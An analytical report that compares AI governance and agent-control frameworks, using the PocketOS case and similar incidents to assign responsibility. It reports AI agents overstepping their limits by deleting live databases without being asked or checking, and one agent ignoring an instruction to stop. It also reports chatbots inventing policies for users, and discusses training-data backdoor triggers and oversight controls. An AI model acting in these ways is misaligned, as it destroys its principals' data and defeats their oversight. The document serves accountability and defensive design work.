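Both may be partly right. Abdelwahab lists limits on where a token works, but he mentions permissions for particular actions only for third-party apps. A token limited to PocketOS's live project might therefore still have been able to delete the live database, even if Crane had wanted it only for domains. A token limited to staging would have prevented the loss, but it could not have changed the live web addresses.

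### Five chances to prevent it

At least five things had to go wrong:

- PocketOS left the token where the agent could read it.
- The token allowed far more than changes to domains.
- Neither Cursor nor Railway stopped the request to ask for confirmation.
- The usual backups were within reach of the same request, and PocketOS's latest separate copy was three months old.
- The agent chose to delete something without being asked and without checking what it was.

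Cursor's part in the third failure is uncertain. According to the documentation Crane quotes, Cursor has guardrails that can stop commands and tool calls, but he does not say whether he had allowed the agent to run commands without approval. If he had, PocketOS would bear more of the responsibility. A filter that looks only for dangerous commands could also easily have missed the deletion, because the agent used curl, a common program for sending web requests, and put the instruction to delete inside the message.

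Railway's main repair, a 48-hour delay on deletions through its API, is probably the strongest remedy. Its dashboard already had this delay, and Railway also delays deleting the backups. The delay works whether the request comes from an agent, a thief or a tired engineer. Crane noticed the deletion within ten minutes, so 48 hours would have been enough for PocketOS. The delay is still short for a company that closes at weekends, because a deletion at 4 p.m. on a Friday would become permanent at 4 p.m. on Sunday, before most offices reopen.

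Abdelwahab also recommends connecting agents through Railway's MCP server, which gives them a fixed set of tools. The customer chooses which projects the agent can reach, and the tokens are short-lived and never stored in a file. His claim that this makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue" is too strong, because a fixed set of tools does not ensure that the agent picks the right one. An agent could also bypass the server and use an old token it finds on the machine, as this one did. PocketOS would need to delete such tokens as well.

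### Fitting the four companies into the frameworks

The next table shows the closest role for each company. It omits the Agentic Trust Framework, which deals with the organisation that runs an agent and has no roles for suppliers.

| Company | EN 304 223 | AI Controls Matrix | CoSAI | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | System Operator, Data Custodian | AI customer | AI system user and governance | Deployer |
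| Anysphere | Developer | Application provider | Application developer, agentic platform provider | System provider |
| Anthropic | Developer | Model provider | Model provider | Model developer |
| Railway | None | Cloud service provider, at a stretch | None | Tooling provider, arguably |

Railway is the hardest to place because it hosted PocketOS's database but not the model. The matrix defines a cloud service provider as a company that hosts AI systems, and CoSAI defines a platform provider as one that supports the hosting, training or running of models. Railway was in much the same position as the payment company in the refund example, because it supplied the service the agent acted on but not the agent.

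CoSAI expects platform providers to supply robust access controls that customers can use to enforce their own policies. Railway's tokens lacked such controls, but this duty does not apply to Railway because CoSAI's definition of a platform provider does not cover it.

### Who was responsible for each failure

The table below assigns each failure to a company, with the function in brackets. The assignments are interpretations, since none of the frameworks discusses the incident.

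| Failure | EN 304 223 | AI Controls Matrix | CoSAI | Singapore | Agentic Trust Framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed token | PocketOS (operational) | PocketOS (operational) | PocketOS (organisational) | PocketOS's security staff (operational) | PocketOS's technical owner (model) |
| Excessive permissions | Anysphere (model) and PocketOS (operational), jointly | PocketOS (operational), perhaps Railway (operational) | PocketOS (organisational) | PocketOS's decision makers (organisational) | PocketOS's technical owner (model) |
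| No confirmation | Anysphere (model) and/or PocketOS (operational) | Anysphere (model) and PocketOS (organisational) | Anysphere (model) | PocketOS's decision makers (organisational) | PocketOS's staff who approve actions (operational) |
| Backups within reach | PocketOS (operational), probably | PocketOS (operational), perhaps Railway (operational) | No clear owner | No clear owner | No clear owner |
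| The agent's choice | Anthropic and Anysphere (model), PocketOS (operational) | Anthropic and Anysphere (model), PocketOS (operational) | Anysphere (model) for behaviour; Anthropic (model) for the model's known weaknesses | PocketOS (organisational) | PocketOS's business owner (organisational) and technical owner (model) |

All five frameworks make PocketOS responsible for the exposed token. That is reasonable, because only PocketOS knew the file existed and could have removed it. They also make PocketOS at least partly responsible for the token's permissions. The older cloud model would do the same, since it makes the customer responsible for accounts and data under every arrangement. But the customer can choose only from the permissions the host offers, and only the matrix might make Railway responsible for what it offered.

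The frameworks differ most on who is responsible for confirmation. CoSAI gives the agentic platform provider primary responsibility for safety controls on an agent's tools and the application developer a supporting role. Anysphere holds both roles, so under CoSAI it can hardly shift the duty to another company. Under Singapore's framework, the deployer should decide which irreversible actions need approval. The Agentic Trust Framework would have required PocketOS to approve every action while the agent was at the Junior level.

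CoSAI's answer suits this part of the incident best, because Anysphere could build an approval step once for all its customers. PocketOS would still need to check that the step was switched on. A coding agent may run hundreds of small commands a day, so approving every one would quickly lead to approval fatigue. It would be more practical to let the agent work freely in staging and block all its access to Railway.

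The clearest gap in the frameworks is responsibility for where the backups were stored. The matrix has a domain for business continuity, and ETSI's principle on protecting assets plausibly covers the database. The other three frameworks do not clearly assign it. The Agentic Trust Framework requires an organisation to reverse an agent's actions "where possible", but it does not require anyone to make reversal possible, so an assessor could accept that PocketOS had no way to undo the deletion.

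No framework clearly makes Railway responsible for delaying deletions, although a delay would have prevented permanent loss even if every other safeguard had failed. Railway's API treated agents like the automated scripts that engineers had used for years. Rules for AI suppliers do not apply to a company like Railway, and rules for deployers apply to it only through a contract. PocketOS could have asked Railway how to undo a deletion before putting live data there, but as a small customer it could hardly have made Railway redesign its API.

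By contrast, several companies share responsibility for the agent's choice. The duty in EN 304 223 to withstand adversarial attacks does not apply, since there was no attacker. The duty to test the system does apply, but PocketOS could not have tried every task that might lead an agent to delete a volume. Crane points out that he was using the most capable model on offer and had written explicit safety rules. The incident is a good reason to judge the suppliers by whether their software can block a destructive action, as well as by how rarely the model attempts one.

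The Cloud Security Alliance acknowledges, in a paper proposing a separate responsibility model for agents, that its matrix does not cover the accountability questions raised when agents operate autonomously, delegate to sub-agents or use other organisations' tools. The proposed model extends the matrix's five roles across ten layers of an agent's design.

The table divides PocketOS's duties among decision makers, security staff, engineers and approvers, but in a small business like PocketOS, the founder may do all of these jobs. A framework can then list what the founder must remember, but it cannot provide a second person who might have noticed the token.

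### Air Canada and the cost to the deployer

None of these frameworks requires anyone to pay compensation for a failure, but courts and tribunals can. A Canadian tribunal, for example, made Air Canada compensate a customer for breaking its chatbot's promise about bereavement travel. CoSAI's account of the case doesn't mention the chatbot's supplier paying any of the compensation.

The ruling assigned responsibility much more simply than the table above does. Air Canada was responsible for what its chatbot told the customer because he had dealt with Air Canada. Of the five frameworks, Singapore's comes closest to this result because it keeps the deployer accountable no matter how the suppliers divide the work.

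By the same reasoning, a rental business that lost its Saturday bookings would complain to PocketOS first, and PocketOS would then have to recover what it could from Railway or Anysphere. Crane had contacted lawyers by the time he published his account. The comparison is limited because Air Canada's customer was an individual relying on a specific promise, while PocketOS's customers are businesses whose contracts may cap or exclude claims for lost data. The loss is also harder to value because it includes days of manual work and perhaps some rentals that never happened.

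A deployer can also lose customers without a ruling against it. The AI Incident Database's *Cursor* page, which also lists the PocketOS deletion, records that in April 2025 Anysphere's support chatbot reportedly invented a login policy for Cursor, and customers cancelled their subscriptions. Anysphere was the deployer in that case, and its customers held it responsible for the chatbot's false statement.

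### Other deletions, and one that was not an agent's

The PocketOS incident closely resembled an earlier one in July 2025, when a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted data from a customer's live database. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. Replit began automatically separating development databases from live ones, improved its tools for reversing changes, and worked on a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. Like Railway's 48-hour delay, these measures limit the damage from a bad decision without relying on the model to decide better.

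Three months after the PocketOS incident, a newer model, Claude Opus 5, mistook a live environment for a test one and destroyed a database, according to the Russian news report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026). Backups saved only part of the data, and Antipov draws a lesson about the consequences of unrestricted access. At least three of the five PocketOS failures seem to have recurred despite the more capable model: excessive permissions, inadequate backups and the agent's own choice.

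Other reports are leads for further investigation. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* covers an allegation that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wiped a developer's files. Crane lists several earlier cases involving Cursor. In one, from December 2025, a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in Cursor's planning mode after an agent ignored an instruction to stop. But Crane compiled the list during a dispute with Cursor, and it doesn't include how many tasks agents complete safely or how often people delete the wrong database themselves.

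The most widely reported case of October 2026 appears not to have involved an agent. The Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* cited unnamed sources who claimed that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of a reality series, *The Challenge Sverige*, weeks before its premiere on 22 November. Gil (2026) repeated the claim in English in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*. The production company, Mastiff, had supposedly given the agent access to its server.

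Priestley (2026) reports in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* that the broadcaster, TV4, then investigated and found that human error had caused the deletion and no AI was involved. TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, also blamed a failed backup. TV4 has an interest in how the story makes it look, but a named executive citing an investigation is better evidence than unnamed sources. The raw footage survived, so the producers could edit the series again, and TV4 postponed it to 2027.

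The Swedish case therefore resembles the PocketOS case only in its backups. Priestley's correction came four days after Gil's article, so a count of deletions by AI agents based on the first reports would have included one that TV4 attributes to a person.

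## What the frameworks cover and where they disagree

The frameworks left gaps in the PocketOS case, such as Railway's lack of a delay on deletions, because each focuses on some of the five areas and leaves the rest to other documents.

In the table, "full" means a framework addresses most of the main work in an area, "partial" means it addresses some of it, and "none" means it has no specific provision for it. Full coverage of operations requires both limits on a running agent and a way to stop it. The marks are judgements about scope, so a framework can be marked "full" even if its requirements are vague or nobody checks them.

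| Framework | Governance | Data | Models | Security | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Full: policy, roles, risk acceptance, internal audit | Full: acquisition, quality, provenance, preparation | Full: design records, testing, documentation | Partial: general risk assessment, but no security group | Partial: monitoring and logs, but no required limits or stop |
| EN 304 223 | Partial: duties between organisations, but few inside them | Partial: mainly protection, documentation and disposal | Partial: documentation and security testing, not general performance | Full: threats, infrastructure, supply chain, attacks | Partial: updates, logs and least privilege, but no stop |
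| AI Controls Matrix | Full: audit, risk, staff, suppliers | Full: at least 24 controls on security and privacy | Full: 13 controls, plus assessments of bias and robustness | Full: seven of the 18 domains | Partial: logs, incidents and output checks, but no stop in the customer's agent control |
| CoSAI | Full: parties for policy, risk and compliance | Full: classification, provenance, access, retention | Full: training, testing, versions, documentation | Partial: access and isolation, but detailed controls come from elsewhere | Full: guardrails, logs, shutdown tests |
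| Singapore's framework | Full: duties of teams, owners and suppliers | Partial: mainly limits on what the agent can reach | Partial: tests of the agent more than the model | Partial: identities, guardrails and staged attacks, but no full catalogue | Full: approvals, gradual release, monitoring, stopping |
| Agentic Trust Framework | Partial: owners and sign-offs for one agent | Partial: inputs, outputs and personal data, not training data | Partial: the agent's accuracy, not the model's development | Partial: identity, access and attack tests, not model weights | Full: limits, promotion, demotion, kill switch |
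| Policies on Paths and MI9 | Partial: authors for rules, but nobody accountable for errors | Partial: rules on data the agent has read (Policies on Paths only) | None: both take the model as given | Partial: permissions and blocked actions | Full: checks on actions and ways to contain the agent |
| TAIP | Partial: a board's claim and its tests | Partial: labels and access, if the claim includes them | Partial: attack tests, if the claim includes them | Partial: measures how well existing tools work | Partial: measures controls but does not stop the agent |
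| AIUC-1 | Full: 15 requirements on accountability | Partial: mainly policies, access and secrets | Partial: tests of the agent, plus the provider's misuse tests | Partial: mainly attacks on the agent, with SOC 2 for wider security | Partial: payment caps and logs, but the stop function is optional |

No framework is rated "full" in every area. The AI Controls Matrix and CoSAI's framework come closest, with four "full" ratings each. But CoSAI presents the compliance controls it mentions as illustrations, not requirements, so the matrix gives an auditor much more to check.

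ISO/IEC 42001, EN 304 223 and the AI Controls Matrix are weaker on operations than on their main subjects, while the frameworks written for agents are weaker on models. Koch and Wellbrock found a similar split when they rated groups of sources by what they cover, though they present the ratings as illustrative. They rated ISO and NIST frameworks low on runtime control and medium on assurance, and research on guardrails high on both.

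### What the Agentic Trust Framework leaves out and adds

Narnaiezzsshaa Truong calls the Agentic Trust Framework (ATF) "necessary but not sufficient". In Truong's view, it covers agent governance well but does not address where a model came from, how its developer governed the training data, whether later fine-tuning changed it, or whether the computers running it are secure.

The broad baselines cover four subjects that ATF mostly leaves out:

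- **Training data.** CoSAI expects model providers to verify the sources and licences of their training data and to test for bias. ATF's data rules start when information reaches the agent.
- **Model weights.** These are the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its behaviour. The AI Controls Matrix lists model theft as a threat. CoSAI recommends cryptographic signatures, which let whoever runs a model check that nobody has altered it.
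- **Suppliers.** ISO/IEC 42001 and the matrix both have controls on suppliers. ATF has no roles for them.
- **Independent audit.** The matrix requires an independent assessment at least once a year. The Cloud Security Alliance requires a security audit before each ATF promotion, but the auditor can come from the same company.

The first omission could matter to the retailer even if its agent had a perfect record. An attacker might have planted examples in the model's training data that made it approve any refund request containing a certain phrase. The agent could still pass every promotion gate if nobody used the phrase during the trial.

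ATF would still limit the damage. Its payment limit and cap on cumulative losses apply whatever caused the agent to approve the refunds, and its kill switch lets staff end the attack. Its promotion and demotion rules also give the retailer a procedure for deciding how much the agent may do. A company could hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate without any of these measures.

Truong probably overstates ATF's coverage of governance. ATF names an owner for each agent and requires approvals, but it has no equivalent of ISO/IEC 42001's company-wide policy or management review. However, RuleMesh's account of a reset after a model change partly answers the concern about fine-tuning, as long as the retailer knows the model has changed.

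### The Agentic Control Plane

The Cloud Security Alliance proposes using several frameworks together. It organises them around the "Agentic Control Plane", a term borrowed from networking, where a control plane decides how traffic should move and other equipment carries it.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Securing the Agentic Control Plane* (2026), a draft for public review, defines the agentic control plane as what an "Agent Owner" uses to orchestrate, monitor and govern agents. Its controls are spread across a system, and no single product provides them all. For the refund agent, they would include the payment credential, the program that holds large refunds, the logs and the kill switch.

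In its June 2026 paper on putting the plane into practice, the Cloud Security Alliance describes four parts that fit together:

| Part | Purpose | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reference architecture | Shows how an agent system is built | Locates the connection between the agent and the payment service |
| Agentic Control Plane | Sets the direction for governing it | Gives the owner authority over payments |
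| ATF | Supplies the zero trust rules | Sets a payment limit and the conditions for promotion |
| MAESTRO, a method for modelling threats | Identifies what could go wrong | Identifies a hostile message that triggers refunds |

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agents* (2026) sets out the architecture's ten layers in three groups. Layers 1–3 cover infrastructure, intelligence and knowledge; layers 4–7 cover agency, environment and execution; and layers 8–10 cover governance and accountability. The paper also connects the architecture to the AI Controls Matrix, which could fill some of ATF's gaps on data and suppliers.

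This account is useful because it separates finding a threat from controlling it. A retailer that adopted ATF without modelling threats might set a careful limit on each refund but overlook a customer who claims 20 small ones. The account also gives one role, the Agent Owner, authority over the agent's behaviour, but only through controls that the owner operates or a supplier makes available. The retailer's Agent Owner could stop the agent but not inspect the model provider's training data.

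The alliance also has an interest in promoting all four parts, including ATF, which its CSAI Foundation has agreed to take over. The account shows how the alliance intends its frameworks to work together, but it includes no test of whether companies that combine them control their agents better.

### The gap that Agent Reliability Profiles address

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) divides assurance into five layers by what each examines. Hsu is a former acting head of the OCC, the US bank regulator, and now works with MLCommons, a non-profit that supports the proposal.

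| Layer | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model and product evaluation | Does the model or product perform well on defined tasks? | A developer's test results |
| Institutional governance | Does the organisation manage AI risk properly? | ISO/IEC 42001 |
| Deployment | What may this particular agent do, and what shows that its limits work? | The proposed profile |
| Identity and authority | Which agent is this, and for whom is it acting? | A digital credential |
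| Runtime control | Should this action go ahead now? | A program that holds a large payment |

The frameworks leave a gap in the deployment layer. Hsu and colleagues consider ISO/IEC 42001 the closest existing scheme to a certificate for reliable agents, but point out that it does not certify any particular agent. Runtime controls do act on a particular agent, but they can block an action without giving outsiders a clear account of what that agent may do.

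AIUC-1 narrows this gap more than the paper indicates, because it certifies a particular agent and requires tests of it. The paper's comparison of institutional frameworks omits AIUC-1. The proposed profile would still add a standard description of the agent's limits. AIUC-1 also gives the vendor more freedom to decide which parts of its system to include.

### What a profile contains

A profile makes one claim that somebody can test: that the agent works reliably within a stated boundary. In the paper's notation, the boundary of a deployment *D* is

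S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

*T* is the agent's autonomy tier and *O* is the setting it works in. *A⁺* and *A⁻* list the types of action it may and may not take, and *C* describes the controls around it. A profile for the refund agent might contain the following.

| Element | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Autonomy tier | T3: handles the whole task, but asks a person for help in defined cases, such as a refund above $200 |
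| Setting | Requests about existing orders from customers in one country, under the current refund policy |
| Permitted actions | Read orders, write to customers, and pay refunds |
| Prohibited actions | Change permissions, edit customer accounts, or create other agents |
| Controls | A separate approval program, a daily cap, a restricted payment credential, and full logs |

The profile must also include "floors", which are conditions the agent must meet whatever its average score. For the retailer, one floor could be that no refund above $200 goes out without approval. If even one such refund goes out during testing, the retailer cannot issue the profile. This is stricter than TAIP's scoring, which let strong results on data partly make up for weak resistance to attacks.

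Hsu and colleagues also judge an agent's autonomy by what people actually do. At tier T2, a person approves every material action. If the approval logs show that staff approve everything without thinking, they reclassify the agent as T3, even though the software still asks for approval. CoSAI's autonomy levels depend more on how a company designs the agent, so a reviewer who approves everything would not necessarily change the level.

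There are three levels of evidence. At Level 1, the organisation compiles the profile from its documents and settings without running the agent. At Level 2, the organisation tests the agent, and at Level 3, a qualified independent assessor runs the tests. The profile's overall level is the lowest of the levels reached for autonomy, setting, actions and controls. If an assessor had verified everything except the controls, which the retailer had only described in a document, the profile would be Level 1 overall.

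Both examples in the paper expire after one month, or sooner if the model, tools or controls change materially. In another example, a bank's agent investigates payment problems but may not move money, and the runtime software blocks a transfer it attempts. When the vendor later releases a new model, the bank suspends the profile until it has retested the agent.

Hsu and colleagues report no pilot, so it is not known whether banks could keep such profiles up to date or would find them useful. They propose first checking whether two institutions describe the same agent in the same words. Banks would then build Level 1 profiles and record the cost, and could stop if it is too high. Tests at Level 2 should reveal problems such as a control that exists in a policy but not in the software. They leave the qualifications and independence of Level 3 assessors for later work.

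### Does accountability stay with the deployer?

Singapore's framework holds the deployer accountable no matter how independently its agent works, because the deployer chose to use the agent and deals with the people it affects. CoSAI ties accountability to control over each action, so as people review fewer actions, accountability moves towards the developer and then the platform supplier.

The positions partly overlap, because CoSAI always holds the deploying organisation accountable for an autonomous agent's boundaries and the rules on intervention. They conflict over who is accountable for what the agent does inside those boundaries. If the refund agent pays a dishonest customer $180 overnight, Singapore's framework holds the retailer accountable, while CoSAI would also look to the software supplier.

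An Australian report suggests that autonomy is only part of the question. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, written for the Australian government, examine what happens when agents from different organisations interact. They distinguish three settings:

- One organisation governs all the agents and can change any of them.
- Several organisations share a set of rules, for example on an online marketplace.
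- Agents meet on the open internet, where no central body governs them.

The deployer can operate fewer of the necessary controls in each successive setting. For example, if shoppers send their own AI agents to claim refunds, the retailer can limit its own agent but cannot inspect theirs. A marketplace could require every agent to prove whom it represents. On the open internet, the retailer would have to verify each agent itself or refuse to deal with it.

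This supports part of each position. Suppliers and marketplaces should answer for controls that only they can operate, as CoSAI's approach implies. But Reid and colleagues also treat entering a riskier setting as the deploying organisation's decision, which is a good reason for the retailer to remain accountable to its customers.

### One accountable party or several?

CoSAI wants each activity to have exactly one accountable party, to prevent overlaps. It warns that without a named owner, work on an incident stalls while companies blame each other. The rule suits tasks that one party can complete alone, such as patching a server.

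ETSI's joint duties address the opposite risk, that a party not assigned a duty will neglect its part in a shared result such as resistance to attack. The AI Controls Matrix partly avoids this difficulty by giving each organisation its own version of a control.

Reid and colleagues identify a harder problem for the one-party rule. Some failures come from how agents interact, and no single agent is at fault. IMDA's example of a support agent that grants refunds while another agent blocks them is one such case. Each agent may follow its instructions correctly and have a diligent owner, but customers still receive contradictory answers.

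Dividing the system into smaller components would not solve this, because somebody would still have to answer for how the components work together. Reid and colleagues want an identifiable party to be answerable for each agent's actions, its guardrails and the business process it carries out. At the retailer, the head of refunds could answer for the whole process while engineers remain responsible for each agent. The experiment with teams of AI agents also found that having a lead for the whole system usually helped, but it did not test human organisations.

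Joint duties are reasonable when two companies both have to act, but one party should check the combined result. ETSI's standard does not require such a check, and CoSAI's rule provides for one only if a company treats testing the whole system as an activity with its own owner.

### How often should evidence be renewed?

The case for periodic audits is that they provide independent evidence. Security Boulevard's *The AI Shared Responsibility Gap* (2026) argues that naming responsible parties is not enough without proof from an outside auditor. It recommends that AI suppliers adopt something like the SOC reports used for cloud services, with evidence at each hand-off between companies. Outside audits take time and money, so frequent full audits would be difficult for a small retailer.

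Some argue that agents change too quickly for infrequent checks. AIUC-1 adds quarterly tests to its annual audit, and CoSAI recommends quarterly reviews of autonomy levels for agents at L3 and above. Reavis (2026), in *Securing the Agentic Control Plane*, calls for a move from checks at a single point in time towards continuous assurance.

The table estimates how long the retailer would wait for its next scheduled check if its provider changed the model without notice. It assumes that the change is equally likely on any day and that the agent handles 200 requests a day.

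| Interval between checks | Example | Average wait | Requests handled while waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | Independent assessment under the AI Controls Matrix | 6 months | 36,500 |
| Three months | AIUC-1's agent tests | 6.5 weeks | 9,100 |
| One month | Validity period in the examples by Hsu and colleagues | 15 days | 3,000 |

More frequent checks shorten the wait, but they may be less independent. The retailer can monitor its own agent every minute, while an outside auditor may see only a sample of logs months later. Reavis describes the Cloud Security Alliance's Valid-AI-ted tool as an early step towards continuous assurance of agents' behaviour, but the tool scores a company's written answers, so running it more often would not show what an agent is doing.

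Continuous evidence is also useful only if the records are complete. Koch and Wellbrock propose a minimum set of records for any action that changes something outside the agent. For a $350 refund, the set would include:

- the agent's identity and authority
- the version of the approval rule and its decision
- the state of the order when the agent acted
- the amount and recipient
- the approval, with the name of the person who gave it
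- the payment company's reference number
- a link to the full log

An auditor could use these records to check a sample of refunds long afterwards. The retailer could therefore run simple checks on every payment, repeat its attack tests whenever the model changes, and pay an outsider once a year to examine both. This would provide recent evidence and some independent review, although the retailer would still need to find out when the model changes.

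### Do the frameworks reduce harm?

A direct test would compare incidents at organisations that follow a framework with incidents at similar organisations that do not. The evidence offered for the frameworks is much weaker. ATF's healthcare example had no comparison group, CoSAI provides no data on incidents, and Hsu and colleagues still list "which Profile measures best predict real incidents" as a research question.

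According to Truong, 65% of the 418 IT and security professionals who responded to a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and the company Token Security in January 2026 reported a security incident involving an AI agent at their organisation in the previous year. Data exposure was the most common effect, at 61%. The survey also found that 82% of organisations had discovered an agent that their IT or security staff did not know about.

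These figures do not show whether certification or clear responsibilities make incidents less likely. They are also an uncertain measure of how often incidents happen. Every reported incident measurably affected the business, so respondents may have left out minor ones. The figure for unknown agents is still a useful warning, because no owner can approve or stop an agent that nobody has recorded.

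The evidence is better for checks on individual actions. Koch and Wellbrock cite *ToolSafe*, a study of software that examines each step an agent proposes. The software reduced harmful tool calls by 65% on average, and agents also completed more legitimate tasks under prompt injection attack. This result supports runtime controls of the kind ATF and MI9 call for, but the study does not test an organisation's policies, a certificate or the division of duties between companies.

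A useful study of certification might need only a few hundred organisations. If 65% of uncertified organisations had an incident each year, comparing about 170 of them with 170 certified ones would give researchers an 80% chance of detecting a rate of 50% among the certified ones, at the usual 5% significance level. Making the comparison fair would be harder. Careful companies may be more likely to seek a certificate, which would make certification look more effective than it is. Certified companies may also keep better logs and notice more incidents, which would make it look less effective.

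Researchers could more easily test whether allocating responsibility clearly helps by using simulated incidents. They could randomly give some teams a table that names who must stop the agent, contact the supplier and repair the damage, and give other teams only a general policy. Comparing how long the two groups took to stop a series of fake refunds would show whether the table helped in the exercise, though a real incident might go differently.
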